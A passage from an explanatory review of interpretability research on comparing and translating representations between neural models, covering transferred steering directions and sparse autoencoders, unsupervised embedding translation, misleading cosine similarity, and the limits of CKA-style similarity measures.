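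Directions that change behaviour transferred less reliably. In Gemma, Chen and colleagues calculated directions that make the model answer in a particular European language, then translated them between the two models. For some languages, the translated direction worked almost as well as the receiving model's own, but for others it hardly worked.

They also translated whole sparse autoencoders. A translated autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because it can only detect features within a subspace with no more dimensions than the smaller model's activation space. But training that started from the translated autoencoder reached a good reconstruction of Pythia 160M's activations with 30 to 50% less computation than training from random weights, even counting the computation used to train the maps.

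The models in each pair come from the same family and learned from the same data, which makes transfer easier. Directions may be harder to move between models from different companies.

### Translating without examples

Learning a map between two models usually requires giving both the same inputs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned maps without shared inputs between text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector and give passages with similar meanings similar vectors. For each pair of models, they had one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages.

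This can work if the two clouds of vectors have nearly the same irregular shape. A rectangle fits onto a copy of itself in several ways, but an irregular cloud may fit well in only one. Jha and colleagues trained a network to translate vectors into a common space and out again. Training rewards it when

- a vector translated to the other model and back ends up where it started,
- pairs of passages keep their similarities, and
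- another network can't distinguish the translated vectors from real ones.

The test was whether each translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of the 8,191 others in the target model. On new text of the same kind as the training text, this was true for 82 to 100% of passages, depending on the pair of models. The table compares three pairs on this text and on medical records.

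| From | To | Correct without translation | Correct, familiar text | Correct, medical records | Cosine, familiar text | Cosine, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Granite | GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| GTR | E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Some of the perfect scores are weak evidence that the method works, because GTE, Stella and E5 are all based on the language model BERT, and their vectors on familiar text could almost always be matched without any translation. The second and third rows are more impressive on familiar text, since Granite, GTR and E5 use three different underlying models. Their results on medical records show how much translation depends on the kind of text. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

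They regard the results as support for a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models with the same objective and kind of input share a structure that can be found without matched examples. The results are good evidence for this on familiar text. But all these models learned to place similar passages close together, so the findings may not extend to the inner layers of language models, which have a different purpose.

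The last two columns also show why cosine similarity can mislead. From GTR to E5, it hardly changed between the two kinds of text, while the share of correct matches fell from 84% to 1%. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (November 2026) shows the same problem between versions of a single model, TESSERA, which turns satellite observations of a place into a vector. Vectors translated from version 1.1 to version 2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.962 with the correct ones, but the correct vector was the closest in only 28% of cases. If the vectors for different places are themselves very similar, a similarity of 0.962 isn't high enough to tell them apart.

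### Why similar spaces can hide different parts

Rotating a model's vectors does not change its neighbour overlap or CKA score with another model. A rotation can turn neurons with one meaning into neurons with several, so two models can score perfectly on either measure without having any neurons in common.

Two models can give identical outputs even if their representation spaces are stretched differently, as the identifiability theorems allow. How the models are trained may determine whether this happens. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct data. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs met their standard for similar distances, regardless of the amount of training data. With weight decay and enough data, pairs met it reliably.

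Models with similar representation spaces don't necessarily have the same features. Sparse autoencoders trained on a single model can describe the same vectors with different dictionaries of features. A rare feature may also have too little effect on a similarity score to show up. In one comparison by Koepke and colleagues, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in one such score, centered kernel alignment (CKA). A model could have an additional feature for refusing certain requests and still get almost the same score.

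Similar representations are weaker evidence of similar circuits than of similar features, because activations at one layer contain the results of earlier steps but not the steps themselves. Pythia and Mamba have many similar features but look up earlier words with different components. Stitching can't reveal this difference, since the second model receives the same vector however the first one computed it.

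Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add the philosophical objection that two models with similar spaces might both represent something other than what researchers think. In a problem they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a mental state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Its causes alone don't determine whether it means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't settle the question either, because both models may respond to the same mixture. Landau and Keren argue that researchers also need to know how later parts of the system use the state, which requires studying the mechanism.
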